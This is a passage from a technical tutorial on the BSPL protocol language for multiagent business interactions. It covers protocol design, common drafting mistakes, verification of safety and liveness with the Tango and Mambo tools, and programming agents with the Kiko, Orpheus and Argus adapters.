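This combination is still a poor design. Buyer may pay as soon as it knows the price, even after rejecting the quote, because BSPL does not wait for Purchase to finish before starting Payment. The designer could make payment depend on the address in the extended *Buy*, but Purchase would first have to list the address among its public parameters. A rejected purchase would then never be complete, because it never gets an address. *Bliss* (Singh, 2014) uses `opt` to mark public parameters that may stay empty. Christie, Chopra and Singh (2022) go further in *Pippi* and allow completion conditions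 such as "a signature or an objection". They also criticise BSPL for requiring all the parts of a combination to share a key, even if each part would otherwise have its own.

In a price inquiry, one role sends a query and the other replies with a result. Singh uses this protocol twice to describe a brokered market, where a trader asks an exchange, which asks a dealer. The query is `out` and the result is `in` between trader and exchange, and the other way round between exchange and dealer. The exchange therefore cannot answer the trader until the dealer has answered the exchange, even though the protocol contains no explicit ordering rule.

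### From requirements to a protocol

Singh, in *Bliss*, sets out a method for designing a protocol from scratch. The designer works through five steps and repeats them as needed:

1. Identify the roles.
2. Decide what information a finished interaction should have produced. This becomes the `parameters` line.
3. List the messages, or smaller protocols, that the roles need to produce that information.
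4. Choose each message's parameters and their marks.
5. Consider whether a role could reasonably send the message when it knows more or less, and add versions of the message for those cases.

The method starts from the final record because designers who start with the messages tend to write down one successful sequence and forbid all others. Singh also sorts parameters by purpose. A parameter may identify the interaction, carry its content, mark a decision, prevent two messages from both occurring, or only force messages into a particular order. In Purchase, `done` marks Buyer's decision and prevents *Buy* and *Reject* from both occurring. Parameters that only force an order are worth questioning, since they often come from an older, stricter design.

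Singh applies the steps to NetBill, the e-commerce protocol from the previous section. The original has six messages in a fixed sequence. The new version has ten schemas, because four of the messages get a second form. The merchant can now make an unsolicited offer or send the goods before the customer accepts, and the customer can pay before the goods arrive. An unsolicited offer has to start a new ID, because otherwise the merchant and the customer might both choose the item for the same purchase.

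The paper demonstrates the method on examples and does not test whether other designers produce better protocols with it.

Many companies already have diagrams of their interactions, often in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), whose choreography diagrams show messages between organisations as boxes connected by arrows. Lichtenstein and colleagues convert these diagrams into BSPL semi-automatically. Their method also needs a data model, which lists the attributes of each kind of object, and a life cycle, which shows how an object such as an invoice moves from "open" to "paid" and which role can move it. The method creates a small protocol for each kind of object and combines these protocols. For example, moving an invoice to "paid" becomes a message from Buyer that has the invoice number and total as `in` and a transaction number as `out`.

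The first version of the protocol does not use the arrows in the diagram. Lichtenstein and colleagues then compare it with the diagram and list the arrows' rules that it violates, and a business expert decides which rules to restore. To require one message before another, they make a parameter `out` in the first message and `in` in the second. To make two messages mutually exclusive, they make the same parameter `out` in both. The table shows how many different message sequences each version permits in their two test cases.

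| Version | Order management | Transport of goods |
|---|---|---|
| Original diagram | 2 | 3 |
| Protocol without the diagram's order rules | 143 | 11,699,340 |
| With exclusion rules only | 58 | 4,948,100 |
| With precedence rules only | 7 | 49 |
| With both | 2 | 3 |

Restoring all the rules, three in the first case and 15 in the second, reproduces the diagram exactly. A higher count isn't better in itself, since in some of the 143 sequences the seller ships goods before payment and the buyer can cancel after shipping, which few shops would want. The benefit comes from dropping rules that an expert can safely drop, such as the rule that the warehouse must not start packing until the customer has paid. The counts assume that each message arrives before anyone sends the next, and the method can't yet handle loops. Designers can instead specify actions in Langshaw, a later language, and software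 translates them into BSPL.

### Common drafting mistakes

The marks are easy to get wrong. Even the slides by the language's inventor, *BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language* (Singh, 2011), contain two of the most common mistakes.

The insurance protocol on the slides marks only the claim number as a key. The message that creates a policy contains a policy number and no claim number, so it has no key, which breaks a rule on an earlier slide. The version in Singh's paper marks both numbers as keys.

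In the shopping cart protocol on the slides, Seller's *quote* and the message that adds an item to the cart both have `in item`, but no message has `out item`, so Seller can never send a quote. Changing `in item` to `out item` in *quote* would fix this, and Seller would then choose what to offer.

A similar fault occurs when a role never receives information it needs that another role has produced. Another version of Purchase, by Singh, has a third role, Shipper, that delivers the goods. Seller's message to Shipper contains only `in` parameters, so it looks redundant. If the designer deletes it, Shipper never learns the address and cannot deliver the goods.

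Letting two roles produce the same `out` parameter is more dangerous, because the protocol appears to work. Chopra and colleagues show a request for quotes in which the customer may state a desired price and the merchant may quote one, both as `out price`. If the two messages cross, the same purchase has two prices. Two roles can both have the parameter as `out` only if an earlier choice by a single role ensures that at most one of them can produce it.

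Singh found this mistake in a diagram from an oceanography project. A requester asks a provider for a service and may cancel, while the provider may send the result. In the BSPL translation, both the cancellation and the result produce the outcome, so if they cross, the request has two outcomes. Singh's verification tool, a forerunner of those in the next section, reported the conflict. In the corrected version, only the provider produces outcomes, and the requester's cancellation produces a release token instead. The provider may send a result or report a failure only before it receives the token. Once it has the token, it can send a new message, *released*, which closes the request.

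## Verifying the protocol before building agents

Some protocol mistakes only show up when two messages cross, and a designer reading line by line can easily miss them. Agents can't always catch them at run time either. When two roles both set the price and their messages cross, as in the previous section, each message is legal in its sender's local state. Chopra and colleagues point out in their tutorial that local checks can't prevent such a conflict, so the designer has to verify the protocol itself. A verifier is a program that reads a protocol and searches for enactments in which something goes wrong.

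### Enactable, safe and live

Singh defined three properties for a verifier to check:

- A protocol is **enactable** if at least one enactment is complete, meaning that every public parameter gets a value.
- It is **safe** if no enactment gives one parameter two values for the same key.
- It is **live** if the agents can continue every enactment, whatever they have sent so far, until it is complete.

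A live protocol is always enactable, because its agents must be able to complete every enactment, including one in which nobody has sent anything yet. An enactment can be complete without succeeding, as when a purchase is rejected. Liveness means only that the agents *can* complete an enactment if the network delivers every message. Any agent may still decide to send nothing.

Singh illustrated the differences with small protocols, several of them variants of the purchase in which Shipper delivers the goods.

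| Protocol | Enactable | Live | Safe | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase with Shipper | yes | yes | yes | |
| The same, but nobody tells Shipper the address | yes | no | yes | A rejection completes the purchase, but after an acceptance Shipper can never deliver |
| The same, but *accept* and *reject* no longer exclude each other | yes | yes | no | Buyer can send both, and then the rejection and the delivery each produce an outcome |
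| Buyer may cancel an order while Seller ships it | yes | yes | no | The cancellation and the goods can cross, and each produces an outcome |
| Two messages each create the ID and one of two required results | no | no | yes | Buyer can send only one of them, so one result is always missing |

Singh counts the protocol in the third row as unsafe because it lets the Buyer both accept and reject the same quote. A sensible Buyer would not do both, but the protocol is the only constraint on the agents, and a verifier cannot assume that their programmers are sensible.

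### Counting the enactments of a small protocol

The toolsuite paper by Chopra and colleagues uses a protocol called Flexible Purchase, the reduced purchase from the first section.

```
Flexible Purchase {
  roles Buyer, Seller
  parameters out ID key, out item, out status, out paid

  Buyer -> Seller: Request[out ID key, out item]
  Seller -> Buyer: Shipment[in ID key, in item, out status]
  Buyer -> Seller: Payment[in ID key, in item, out paid]
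}
```

A verifier only needs to track which messages are in transit and which parameters each role knows, such as the item, and can ignore their actual values. This makes the search finite, since a purchase of figs and a purchase of jam count as the same case.

There are six events, because each of the three messages is sent and then arrives. Buyer must send *Request* first, because the other two messages need an ID and an item that only *Request* creates. The other five events can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. *Shipment* must be sent before it arrives, which leaves 60 of these orders, and *Payment* must also be sent before it arrives, which leaves 30.

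Seller may ship only once it knows the ID and the item. *Request* and *Payment* both contain them, so receiving either one is enough. An order is therefore illegal if Seller ships before receiving anything, and in such an order the only event that can come between Buyer's request and the shipment is Buyer's sending of *Payment*. That leaves two cases:

- Seller ships immediately after Buyer sends the request. The other four events can follow in any order in which *Payment* leaves before it arrives, which gives 24 / 2 = 12 orders.
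- Buyer sends the request and the payment, and then Seller ships. The three arrivals can follow in any order, which gives 6.

Removing these 18 leaves 12 legal orders. In ten of them, *Request* arrives before Seller ships. In the other two, Seller ships based on the payment alone.

The paper's tool also reports 12 maximal paths, meaning orders that no further event can extend. The printed list appears to swap the names *Shipment* and *Payment*, because in half of its orders Seller ships before receiving anything. The tool counts 40 paths in all, including unfinished ones: 1 with no events, then 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 12 with one to six events, respectively.

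If agents can send *n* messages and none depends on another, the 2*n* send and receive events have (2*n*)! / 2ⁿ possible orders. That is 6 orders for two messages, 90 for three, 113,400 for five and about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ for ten. A protocol that lets agents act without waiting is therefore harder to check by listing its enactments than a strict one, which may have only a handful.

### The 2012 verifier

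Singh's verifier avoids the list by turning the protocol into a set of logical statements. Their language, Precedence, has events, "and", "or" and "not", and can express that one event happens before another or at the same time. For the purchase with Shipper, typical statements are:

- Either Buyer never receives *quote*, or Seller sends it earlier.
- Either Seller never sends *quote*, or Seller already knows the item.
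- Either Seller never learns the price, or it learns the price from a message that it sends or receives.

A satisfiability solver, a standard program that finds values making a set of logical statements true, then looks for a run of events that fits all the statements. Singh sketches a proof that these runs correspond exactly to the enactments the protocol allows. To check a property, the verifier adds statements describing what to look for.

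| Property | Added statements | The property holds if the solver finds |
|---|---|---|
| Enactability | Every public parameter gets a value | a run |
| Safety | Agents send two messages that produce the same parameter | no run |
| Liveness | Agents have sent everything they could, every message has arrived, and a public parameter still has no value | no run, and the protocol is enactable |

Any run the solver finds when checking safety or liveness is a counterexample that the designer can read. The purchase with Shipper needs 99 statements in total, and FIPA's request protocol needs 207. Singh published these counts but no running times.

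### How Tango reduces the search

A verifier can check safety and liveness without trying every order of events. Safety depends only on which messages the agents have sent. Liveness depends only on which parameters have values once nothing more can happen, because agents can extend any unfinished enactment until it reaches that point. All 12 orders of Flexible Purchase contain the same six events and leave both roles with the same knowledge, so the verifier needs to check only one of them.

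Singh and Christie, in *Tango* (2021), built a verifier on this idea. It treats two enactments as equivalent if they contain the same events in any order, and it tries to follow only one from each group. It grows a tree in which each branch is an enactment, and it works as follows:

1. Work out which events can disable which messages. An event disables a message if it gives the sender a parameter that the message marks as `out` or `nil`. Nothing can disable the arrival of a message already on its way.
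2. Mark two events as incompatible if at least one is a sending and one of them disables the other, or disables something that the other may depend on.
3. Start with an empty enactment and list every event that could happen next.
4. If any of these events can neither disable anything nor be disabled, add it to the branch and ignore the alternatives for now. They will still be possible afterwards.
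5. Otherwise, sort the events into groups with no incompatible pair inside a group. Split the tree into one branch per group, and start each branch with any event from its group.
6. Repeat from step 3 until nothing more can happen, then check the property.

Finding the smallest number of groups in step 5 is a hard problem (minimal graph colouring), so Tango uses a quick approximate method. Extra groups slow Tango down but don't make its answer wrong.

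In Flexible Purchase, no event disables another message, so the tree never branches. The tool reports one maximal path and seven states, which are the empty state and the state after each event. Each check takes about a millisecond.

Singh and Christie use a protocol with a real conflict, in which Buyer may try to cancel an order. The version shown here has clearer names.

```
Order {
  roles Buyer, Seller
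  parameters out ID key, out item, out price, out outcome

  Buyer -> Seller: Order[out ID key, out item, out price]
  Buyer -> Seller: Cancel[in ID key, nil paid, nil shipped, out rescind]
  Buyer -> Seller: Pay[in ID key, in item, in price, out paid]
  Seller -> Buyer: Ship[in ID key, in item, nil rescind, out shipped]
  Seller -> Buyer: ConfirmCancel[in ID key, in rescind, nil shipped, out outcome]
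  Seller -> Buyer: ConfirmPay[in ID key, in paid, out outcome]
}
```

After *Order* arrives, Buyer may cancel or pay, and Seller may ship. Paying disables *Cancel*, so Tango splits the tree between them. A second split separates the case in which Seller ships first from the case in which the cancellation arrives first. A third arises because Seller can confirm either the cancellation or the payment, but not both. The finished tree has four branches:

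- Buyer pays, and Seller ships and confirms the payment.
- Buyer asks to cancel and then pays. Seller ships before the cancellation arrives, and confirms the payment.
- Buyer asks to cancel and then pays. The cancellation arrives before Seller has shipped, and Seller confirms the cancellation.
- The same happens, except that Seller confirms the payment.

Buyer pays in every branch because Tango extends each one until nobody can send anything, and no rule stops Buyer from paying after a request to cancel. The protocol is live and safe because the outcome has a value in all four branches and only Seller sets it. Without the reduction, the tree has 490 branches.

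Singh and Christie sketch a proof that the smaller tree contains an equivalent of every maximal enactment in the full one. They also measured both versions for five protocols on a laptop.

| Protocol | States, full tree | Branches, full tree | Time, full tree | States, Tango | Branches, Tango | Time, Tango |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order with cancellation (above) | 1,495 | 490 | 655 ms | 22 | 4 | 8 ms |
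| Block Contra, a test case with subtle races | 1,802 | 612 | 636 ms | 14 | 2 | 8 ms |
| Independent, an ideal case for reduction | 453 | 90 | 157 ms | 11 | 1 | 3 ms |
| NetBill, the ten-message version | 4,097 | 1,246 | 2,688 ms | 62 | 8 | 38 ms |
| Laboratory order from the HL7 healthcare standard | 59,259 | 17,814 | 70,953 ms | 69 | 14 | 76 ms |

For the laboratory order, the time falls from 71 seconds to less than a tenth of a second. The full tree comes from a 2020 tool, by the same group, that treats every order of events as a separate enactment. The table contains no times for the 2012 verifier, so it doesn't show how much faster Tango is than the solver-based method.

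Tango removes the growth that comes from reordering, but not from real choices. A protocol with ten independent choices, each between two mutually exclusive messages, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 enactments with different events, and the tree needs a branch for each. The five protocols are too small to show where this becomes a practical problem. Designers who replace one part of a large combined protocol can also use a check called refinement, which Christie develops for this purpose in *Information-based Decentralized Systems* (2022).

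The proof covers the method, but the software may still contain errors. The documentation of *Protocheck*, an earlier checker for BSPL, warns that "there are probably still some bugs".

### Reading a counterexample

Chopra and colleagues also give a faulty version of Flexible Purchase that differs only in *Shipment*, which has `out paid` instead of `out status`.

```
Seller -> Buyer: Shipment[in ID key, in item, out paid]
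Buyer -> Seller: Payment[in ID key, in item, out paid]
```

The liveness check fails and reports a path that the agents cannot extend to completion. In the tool's notation, `!` means a message is sent, `?` means a message arrives, and B and S are the two roles.

```
B!Request, B!Payment, S?Payment, S?Request
```

A designer can read it by writing down what each role knows at the end. Buyer has asked and paid, and both messages have arrived, so Buyer and Seller know the ID, the item and `paid`. Seller can't send *Shipment*, because that message must create `paid`, which Seller already knows. Buyer has nothing left to send, so the purchase is stuck with no value for the public parameter `status`.

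This path fails because no message in the protocol produces `status`, not because Buyer pays early. If Buyer waited for Seller to ship first, `status` would still have no value. The path is only one example of the failure, so the designer should check which public parameter is missing at its end and then find the message that ought to produce it.

The safety check fails too. It names `paid` as the parameter with two sources and reports this path:

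```
B!Request, B!Payment, S?Request, S!Shipment
```

Here the payment is still in transit when the request arrives. Seller doesn't know `paid` yet, so the protocol allows it to ship and set `paid` itself, even though Buyer has already set it. The last event in such a path is usually the second message to set the parameter, sent while the message that would have prevented it is still in transit.

Changing `out paid` back to `out status` in *Shipment* repairs both faults. Deleting `status` from the `parameters` line instead makes the protocol live, since either message now completes it, but it remains unsafe because both roles can still set `paid`. Giving *Shipment* both `out status` and `out paid` also leaves the protocol unsafe, and a payment that arrives early still blocks the shipment. Both checks are therefore worth rerunning after every change.

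Simpler checks find some faults without a search. Singh recommends looking for messages that nobody can ever send, such as the quote in the shopping cart protocol from the previous section, and for parameters that no message produces. The second check would have caught the missing `status`.

### Requirements that safety and liveness leave out

Flexible Purchase passes both the safety and liveness checks, but a shop that requires payment before shipping should not use it. In 7 of the 12 orderings, Seller ships before the payment arrives, and in 3 of those Buyer has not yet sent it. Verifying safety and liveness will not reveal this problem, because neither definition mentions payment. Tango's reduction makes the problem worse, because it treats orderings that differ only in whether the payment came first as equivalent.

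In 2025, Chopra, Christie and Singh, in *Requirement Patterns for Engineering Multiagent Interaction Protocols*, introduced a tool called Mambo that lets designers state such requirements. It uses the Precedence language from 2012, without the operator for simultaneous events. For Flexible Purchase, a designer could write:

```
no Shipment or Seller:Payment before Shipment
```

This means that Seller either never ships or receives the payment before shipping. The designer also specifies whether the requirement should hold in all enactments, in some or in none. Mambo builds a tree as Tango does, but it keeps both orders of any two events whose order matters to the requirement. It stops following a branch once it has determined the answer for that branch.

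Flexible Purchase fails this requirement. Adding `in paid` to *Shipment* repairs it, because Seller must then receive the payment before shipping. The protocol remains safe and live, but it allows only 5 of the original 12 message orders.

The order protocol with cancellation has a less obvious problem, which Singh and Christie do not comment on. In the last of its four branches, Seller has received the cancellation and can no longer ship, yet it confirms the payment, which completes the purchase. Buyer has paid for goods that will never come, even though the protocol is live and safe. Checking that every enactment satisfies `no ConfirmPay or Ship` would expose this.

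Adding `nil rescind` to *Pay* stops Buyer from paying after asking to cancel, but it makes the protocol non-live. If the cancellation request and the goods cross in transit, Seller can't confirm the cancellation because it has shipped, Buyer can't pay because it has asked to cancel, and the purchase never gets an outcome. Adding `in shipped` to *ConfirmPay* is a better repair. Seller can then confirm a payment only for goods it has sent, and can otherwise confirm the cancellation. This keeps the protocol live and safe, although a Buyer who has already paid would need a refund, and the protocol has no message for that.

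Mambo's main example is Sale, a protocol with ten messages between a buyer, a seller, a bank and a shipper. It has 639 enactments. Chopra, Christie and Singh checked it for safety, liveness, messages that nobody can send, and eight requirements of the people involved, such as "if the seller has been paid, it either delivers or refunds, but not both". Each check took between 14 and 44 milliseconds. Sale failed two of them:

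- No enactment allows delivery before the bank transfers the money, although the authors wanted this to be possible. They suggest a change to the message that tells the shipper to ship.
- The seller can withdraw an offer that the buyer has already rejected. The authors regard this as harmless, because the offer is dead either way, and argue that preventing it would complicate the protocol for no gain.

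The second result shows that a failed check can mean the requirement was too strict. The designer has to decide whether to change the protocol or the requirement.

Precedence can express only whether events happen and in what order, so a designer can't use it to require that a refund equals the price or that goods leave within five days of payment. Mambo also checks only the requirements that someone has written down. The paper's ten patterns, which include safety and liveness, are a first attempt at a checklist, but they come from one example protocol, and the paper leaves a fuller catalogue to future work.

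## Programming agents from the protocol

Once a protocol has passed its checks, each principal can have a programmer build an agent for one of the protocol's roles. An adapter, a generic program between the network and the agent's decision logic, loads the protocol and applies its rules, so the programmer does not have to write them into the agent again. The decision logic only chooses which enabled messages to send and fills in their missing values.

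BSPL's developers have built several adapters. Kiko is for agents written in Python, while Orpheus and Argus are for goal-directed agents in Jason or similar languages.

### The adapter's loop

A Kiko programmer first writes a short configuration that names the protocol, the agent that plays each role, and the agents' network addresses. While the agent runs, the adapter repeats these steps:

1. Receive a message whenever the network delivers one.
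2. Check the message against the local state, and discard it if it contradicts a value the agent already knows.
3. Record the message in the local state.
4. Work out which messages the agent may now send.
5. Call the decision logic, which fills in the messages it wants to send, if any.
6. Check all the filled-in messages together, as one set.
7. If the set passes, record its messages in the local state and send them. If it fails, send none of them.

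A sent message also changes the local state, so the adapter then works out the enabled messages again.

The programmer never writes an instruction to receive a message. As Chopra and colleagues point out, Kiko code cannot stop and wait for one particular message. This rules out the deadlock from the earlier section, in which a seller waits for an acceptance while a rejection sits in its inbox.

### Working out the enabled messages

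The adapter keeps a separate record of known values for each enactment, which Kiko calls a context. When the agent sends or receives a message, the adapter runs a procedure like this one:

```
for each context c that shares a key value with the new message:
    for each message schema m that this agent may send:
        if c has a value for every "in" parameter of m
        and c has no value for any "out" parameter of m
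        and c has no value for any "nil" parameter of m:
            copy the "in" values from c into a blank copy of m
            add this copy to the enabled messages
```

In the earlier section's example of two purchases, the bat has ID 1 and the ball has ID 2. When the quote for the bat arrives, the adapter looks only at ID 1 and prepares a *Buy* and a *Reject*. Processing a new message therefore takes no more work when the agent has thousands of other purchases open. A blank *RFQ* is always available.

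The same procedure combines messages from several senders, such as the labels and wrapped items in the warehouse. A label carries only an order number, so the adapter matches it to every wrapped item with that number. The programmer writes one function that completes *Packed* messages and doesn't need to know which message arrived last.

### A buyer in Kiko

In Kiko, a decision maker is a piece of decision logic. The one below, adapted from the Kiko paper, accepts any price under €20 and rejects the rest.

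```python
@adapter.decision
def answer_quotes(enabled):
    for buy in enabled.messages(Buy):
        if buy["price"] < 20:
            buy.bind(done="accepted")
        else:
            reject = next(enabled.messages(Reject, ID=buy["ID"]))
            reject.bind(done="rejected")
```

The first line registers the function with the adapter, which by default calls it after every message the agent sends or receives. `enabled` holds the enabled messages from all the agent's purchases, and `bind` fills in a missing value. When the function ends, the adapter collects the messages that are now complete and tries to send them.

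The function doesn't specify the order of events or check whether a quote has arrived, because no *Buy* is available until one has. It also needs no change if the designer lets Seller withdraw quotes with *Rescind*, because the adapter omits any *Buy* that a withdrawal has disabled.

A programmer can also run a decision maker at start-up, at a set time, or when another part of the agent signals an event. Chopra and colleagues give the example of a buyer that handles payments once a day at 17:00 and pays only for purchases whose shipment has arrived. Their protocol allows earlier payment, so waiting is this buyer's own policy.

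### A decision maker that says yes and no

Christie and colleagues include a deliberately faulty decision maker, which looks roughly like this:

```python
@adapter.decision
def indecisive(enabled):
    buy = next(enabled.messages(Buy))
    reject = next(enabled.messages(Reject, ID=buy["ID"]))
    buy.bind(done="accepted")
    reject.bind(done="rejected")
```

Each message is legal by itself, but together they give `done` two values, so the adapter sends neither. The contradiction stays inside Buyer's agent, and Seller knows only that it hasn't received an answer.

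With the hand-coded customer from the earlier section, the outcome of the same mistake depended on which message arrived first. Here the outcome is the same in every run, so the mistake is much easier to reproduce.

If the two answers come from separate decision makers, the fault can't occur. Suppose one function accepts a quote, and another would reject it an hour later because a cheaper quote has arrived. By then *Reject* is no longer enabled, so the second function has nothing to fill in. Kiko also offers decision makers that handle one message at a time, and these can't produce a contradictory set either.

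### Sending several messages or none

Christie and colleagues argue that the adapter should not send one message from a contradictory set and drop the other, because the choice would be arbitrary and could start a purchase that nobody intended. The all-or-none rule is also useful for sending related messages together. Suppose Buyer has €20 to spend on presents and holds quotes of €5 for a bat, €8 for a ball and €12 for a hat. Its decision maker can accept the ball and the hat and reject the bat in one set. A seller can also send a delivery to a customer and an order to its own supplier together, even though the two messages belong to different protocols.

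The rule covers sending but not delivery. The network may still lose one message of a set and deliver the others.

Kiko's check on a set is also stricter than the protocol. In the order protocol from the previous section, Buyer may ask to cancel and then pay. But *Cancel* marks `paid` as `nil`, and *Pay* creates `paid`, so the adapter blocks a set that contains both. Buyer has to send them in two steps. The published rule for Orpheus compares only the `out` parameters within a set, so it would allow the pair.

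While a decision maker runs, Kiko's adapter records no new messages, so the enabled messages can't go out of date and the adapter only has to compare the filled-in messages with one another. Christie and colleagues prove that this shorter check is enough. They also consider running decision makers in parallel to use several processors. Two of them could then answer the same quote differently, so the adapter would have to check each set of filled-in messages against the whole local state.

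Because the agent runs one decision at a time, a function that waits an hour for a manager's approval holds up the whole agent. The agent can instead request approval through a second protocol, in which one role sends *Ask* and the other replies with *Approve*, and continue with other purchases in the meantime. However, only the decision logic connects the two protocols, so the Purchase protocol doesn't prevent Buyer from buying without approval.

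### Choosing between several sellers

Because `enabled` covers every purchase, a decision maker can compare them. The Kiko paper's example finds the *Buy* with the lowest price and fills it in:

```python
@adapter.decision
def cheapest(enabled):
    buys = enabled.messages(Buy)
    best = min(buys, key=lambda b: b["price"])
    best.bind(done=True)
```

With Kiko's default trigger, the code fails in a way the paper does not mention. Suppose Buyer asks three shops for the same bat, and the quotes arrive in the order €9, €7, €8. The function runs as each quote arrives. It has already accepted any earlier quotes, so only one *Buy* is available each time, and it accepts all three. Buyer ends up with three bats. The function also runs earlier, after Buyer sends its requests, and Python's `min` raises an error because there is nothing to compare.

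The adapter does not block these three purchases, since they are separate and each is legal. A correct version would run at a set time, accept the cheapest quote and reject the others in one set. It would also check the local state for an earlier purchase, in case a late quote arrives the next day.

### Orpheus and Argus

Orpheus generates Jason code from the protocol. For each kind of message, the generated code includes a rule that finds the enabled ones. For a quote, the rule requires a known ID, a known item for that ID, and no known price. The programmer writes plans that use these rules. This is the NetBill merchant's plan for sending goods:

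```
+!send_goods(Id, Item, Customer)
   : enabled(goods(Id, Item, Outcome, out)[receiver(Customer)])
   <- !complete(goods(Id, Item, Outcome, Shipped)[receiver(Customer)]);
      !attempt(goods(Id, Item, Outcome, Shipped)[receiver(Customer)]).
```

The trigger is a goal, marked `+!`, instead of an arriving message. The condition checks that the merchant may legally send the goods, and `out` marks the missing value. The programmer also writes the plan for `complete`, which supplies that value. The generated code for `attempt` checks and sends the message.

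Baldoni and colleagues argue that this matches how agents should work, since an agent sends a message to advance its goals, not because another message has just arrived. They also think it somewhat unnecessary for Kiko to compute every enabled message when the agent may be interested in only one kind.

The Orpheus programmer has to decide when to pursue each goal. If the merchant pursues `send_goods` before the customer has accepted, the goal fails because its condition isn't met, and the programmer has to arrange another attempt. Similarly, if figs and jam are both ready in the warehouse when Packer pursues its goal, Jason picks one, and Packer has to pursue the goal again to report the other. Unlike in the hand-coded version, the second report stays available until Packer sends it.

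Argus keeps the older style, in which messages trigger plans, but generates the plans. In the main example, a teaching assistant's agent can grade an answer once it has both the student's response and the professor's solution. With some fields left out, the generated code is:

```
+rubric(Test, Question, Solution)
   : response(Test, Question, Answer)
   <- !send_result(Test, Question, Answer, Solution).

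+response(Test, Question, Answer)
   : rubric(Test, Question, Solution)
   <- !send_result(Test, Question, Answer, Solution).

+!send_result(Test, Question, Answer, Solution)
   <- // insert code to compute Grade here
      .emit(result(Test, Question, Answer, Solution, Grade)).
```

The generator determines which messages together supply everything that *result* needs, and writes one plan for each message that could arrive last. It adds conditions where necessary to stop a plan from running after a conflicting message. The programmer replaces the comment with code that computes the grade. `.emit` checks the message before sending it.

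These are the two handlers that the hand-coded Packer needed, so the programmer can no longer forget one. But if Argus generated code for the warehouse in the same way, it would repeat Packer's other fault. When the label arrived after the figs and the jam, the plan for labels would run for only one of the two items. The grading example avoids this because each response matches exactly one solution.

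The programmer must also choose between competing plans. In a medical example, a clinic can collect a sample itself, send the patient to a collector, or have the patient make an appointment. Argus generates a plan for each option, all with the same trigger. Jason takes the first plan that applies, so the clinic would always collect the sample itself. Christie and colleagues merge the three plans in their finished agent into one that selects among the options.

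| | Kiko | Orpheus | Argus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Python | Jason | AgentSpeak, the language that Jason extends |
| What the tool provides | A library that finds enabled messages and checks sets | Generated rules that do the same | Generated plans with gaps, and a library that checks each message |
| What starts the decision logic | Any message by default, or a chosen event or time | A goal | The last message needed, or a goal |
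| What the programmer writes | Functions that choose messages and fill them in | Goals, plans for pursuing them, and the missing values | The missing values, and the choice between competing plans |
| Can send several different messages or none | Yes | Yes | No |

Chopra and colleagues rated Kiko as stable and Orpheus as a beta version in 2025.

### What a change in the protocol costs

Baldoni and colleagues use NetBill to show how the cost of a change differs between the two styles. These are the messages in their starting version, in which *epo* is the payment order:

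```
Customer -> Merchant: request[out ID key, out item]
Merchant -> Customer: quote[in ID key, in item, out price]
Customer -> Merchant: accept[in ID key, in item, in price, out decision, out outcome]
Customer -> Merchant: reject[in ID key, in item, in price, out decision, out done]
Merchant -> Customer: goods[in ID key, in item, in outcome, out shipped]
Customer -> Merchant: epo[in ID key, in item, in price, in shipped, out cc]
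Merchant -> Customer: receipt[in ID key, in price, in cc, out chit, out done]
```

A purchase is complete when ID, item and `done` have values. The merchant can't send *goods* before the customer accepts, because *goods* needs `outcome`, which only *accept* produces. If the merchant's principal wants to ship earlier, perhaps to regular customers, the designer can delete `in outcome` from *goods*, and the merchant may then ship as soon as it has the request.

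This version fails the safety check. In the original, a customer must accept before paying, so it cannot reject after paying. In the new version, a customer can receive the goods without accepting, pay for them, and then reject the quote while the merchant's receipt is in transit. *Reject* and *receipt* both produce `done`, so the purchase gets two values for it. Baldoni and colleagues fix this by deleting `out done` from *reject*.

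The repair makes the protocol safe but has a side effect that they do not discuss. Only *receipt* now produces `done`, so a rejected purchase completes only if the merchant ships anyway and the customer pays. The protocol allows both, so it remains live, but most rejected purchases would stay open indefinitely. A better repair leaves `out done` in *reject*, and adds `nil cc` to *reject* and `nil done` to *epo*. The customer can then reject or pay, but not both. Because the customer sends both messages, its own adapter can enforce the choice.

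The programmer only has to delete `Outcome` from the merchant's Orpheus plan for sending goods. In the handler style, the merchant has a single plan that ships when *accept* arrives. To use the new freedom, the programmer must add plans that ship after receiving a request, sending a quote or receiving a rejection, and must update the states that track each sale. A later rule, such as shipping only to friendly customers, takes one condition in the Orpheus plan. With handlers, the programmer must add it to every plan or to a shared one, as in the warehouse.

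The change is small but easy to get wrong. If the programmer forgets to delete `Outcome`, the plan still looks for four fields and never matches the new three-field message, so the merchant stops shipping. A Kiko decision maker reads fields by name, so it might need no edit. But once the merchant loads the new protocol, a decision maker that fills in every available *goods* message would start shipping before customers accept. The old protocol enforced the wait for acceptance, so a merchant that still wants to wait must now add that rule to its decision logic.

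Some protocol changes don't affect an agent's code. In another Kiko example, Seller may deliver once it knows `payment`, which Buyer supplies in *Buy*. The designer then lets Buyer pay through a bank, which sends Seller the same parameter in a *Transfer* message. Seller's adapter makes *Deliver* available in either case, so Seller's decision logic stays the same.

However, the published version of this change is unsafe because Buyer can both request a transfer and send *Buy*, in which case Seller receives two payments for one purchase. The designer can prevent this by adding `nil txinfo` to *Buy* and `nil payment` to the transfer request, where `txinfo` is the parameter that the request creates. Even a protocol change that needs no new code must be verified again.

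### Which faults remain

The table returns to the three faults that Baldoni and colleagues found in hand-coded agents.

| Fault | Prevented | Caught only at run time | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats that do not match | Agents whose adapters load the same protocol use the same fields | The adapter discards an incoming message that contradicts known values | The agents use different versions of the protocol or adapters that encode messages differently, or interpret a value differently, such as a price in euros or dollars |
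| Illegal combinations | After one answer, the adapter no longer makes the other available | The adapter blocks a set that contains both answers | Each message is legal but the result is unwanted, such as three bats |
| Unexpected order | In Kiko and Orpheus, the programmer writes no handlers for different orders of arrival | Nothing | Decision logic runs too early, or doesn't run when something happens without a message |

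The last cell matters for agents that deal with physical goods. Packer may have the label and the wrapped figs while a worker is still closing the box. No message arrives when the box is finished, so another part of the agent has to signal an event, or the decision maker may not run again. Christie and colleagues list better support for such events as future work for Kiko.

The method also introduces new faults. In Orpheus, a leftover field such as `Outcome` silently disables a plan, and two fields in the wrong order are harder to spot. If the programmer swaps the ID and the item throughout the plan for *goods*, the merchant still sends a correct message, because the plan copies each value back to its original position. But any code in the plan that looks up stock will search for an item called "1".

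Kiko refers to parameters by name, which prevents mistakes of position, but a programmer can still get a name wrong. In the paper's example for requesting approval, the key in *Ask* is called `aID`, but the decision maker fills in `ID`. In Kiko, a message is complete only when every parameter has a value, so the adapter would never send the request, and the buyer would keep waiting for approval.

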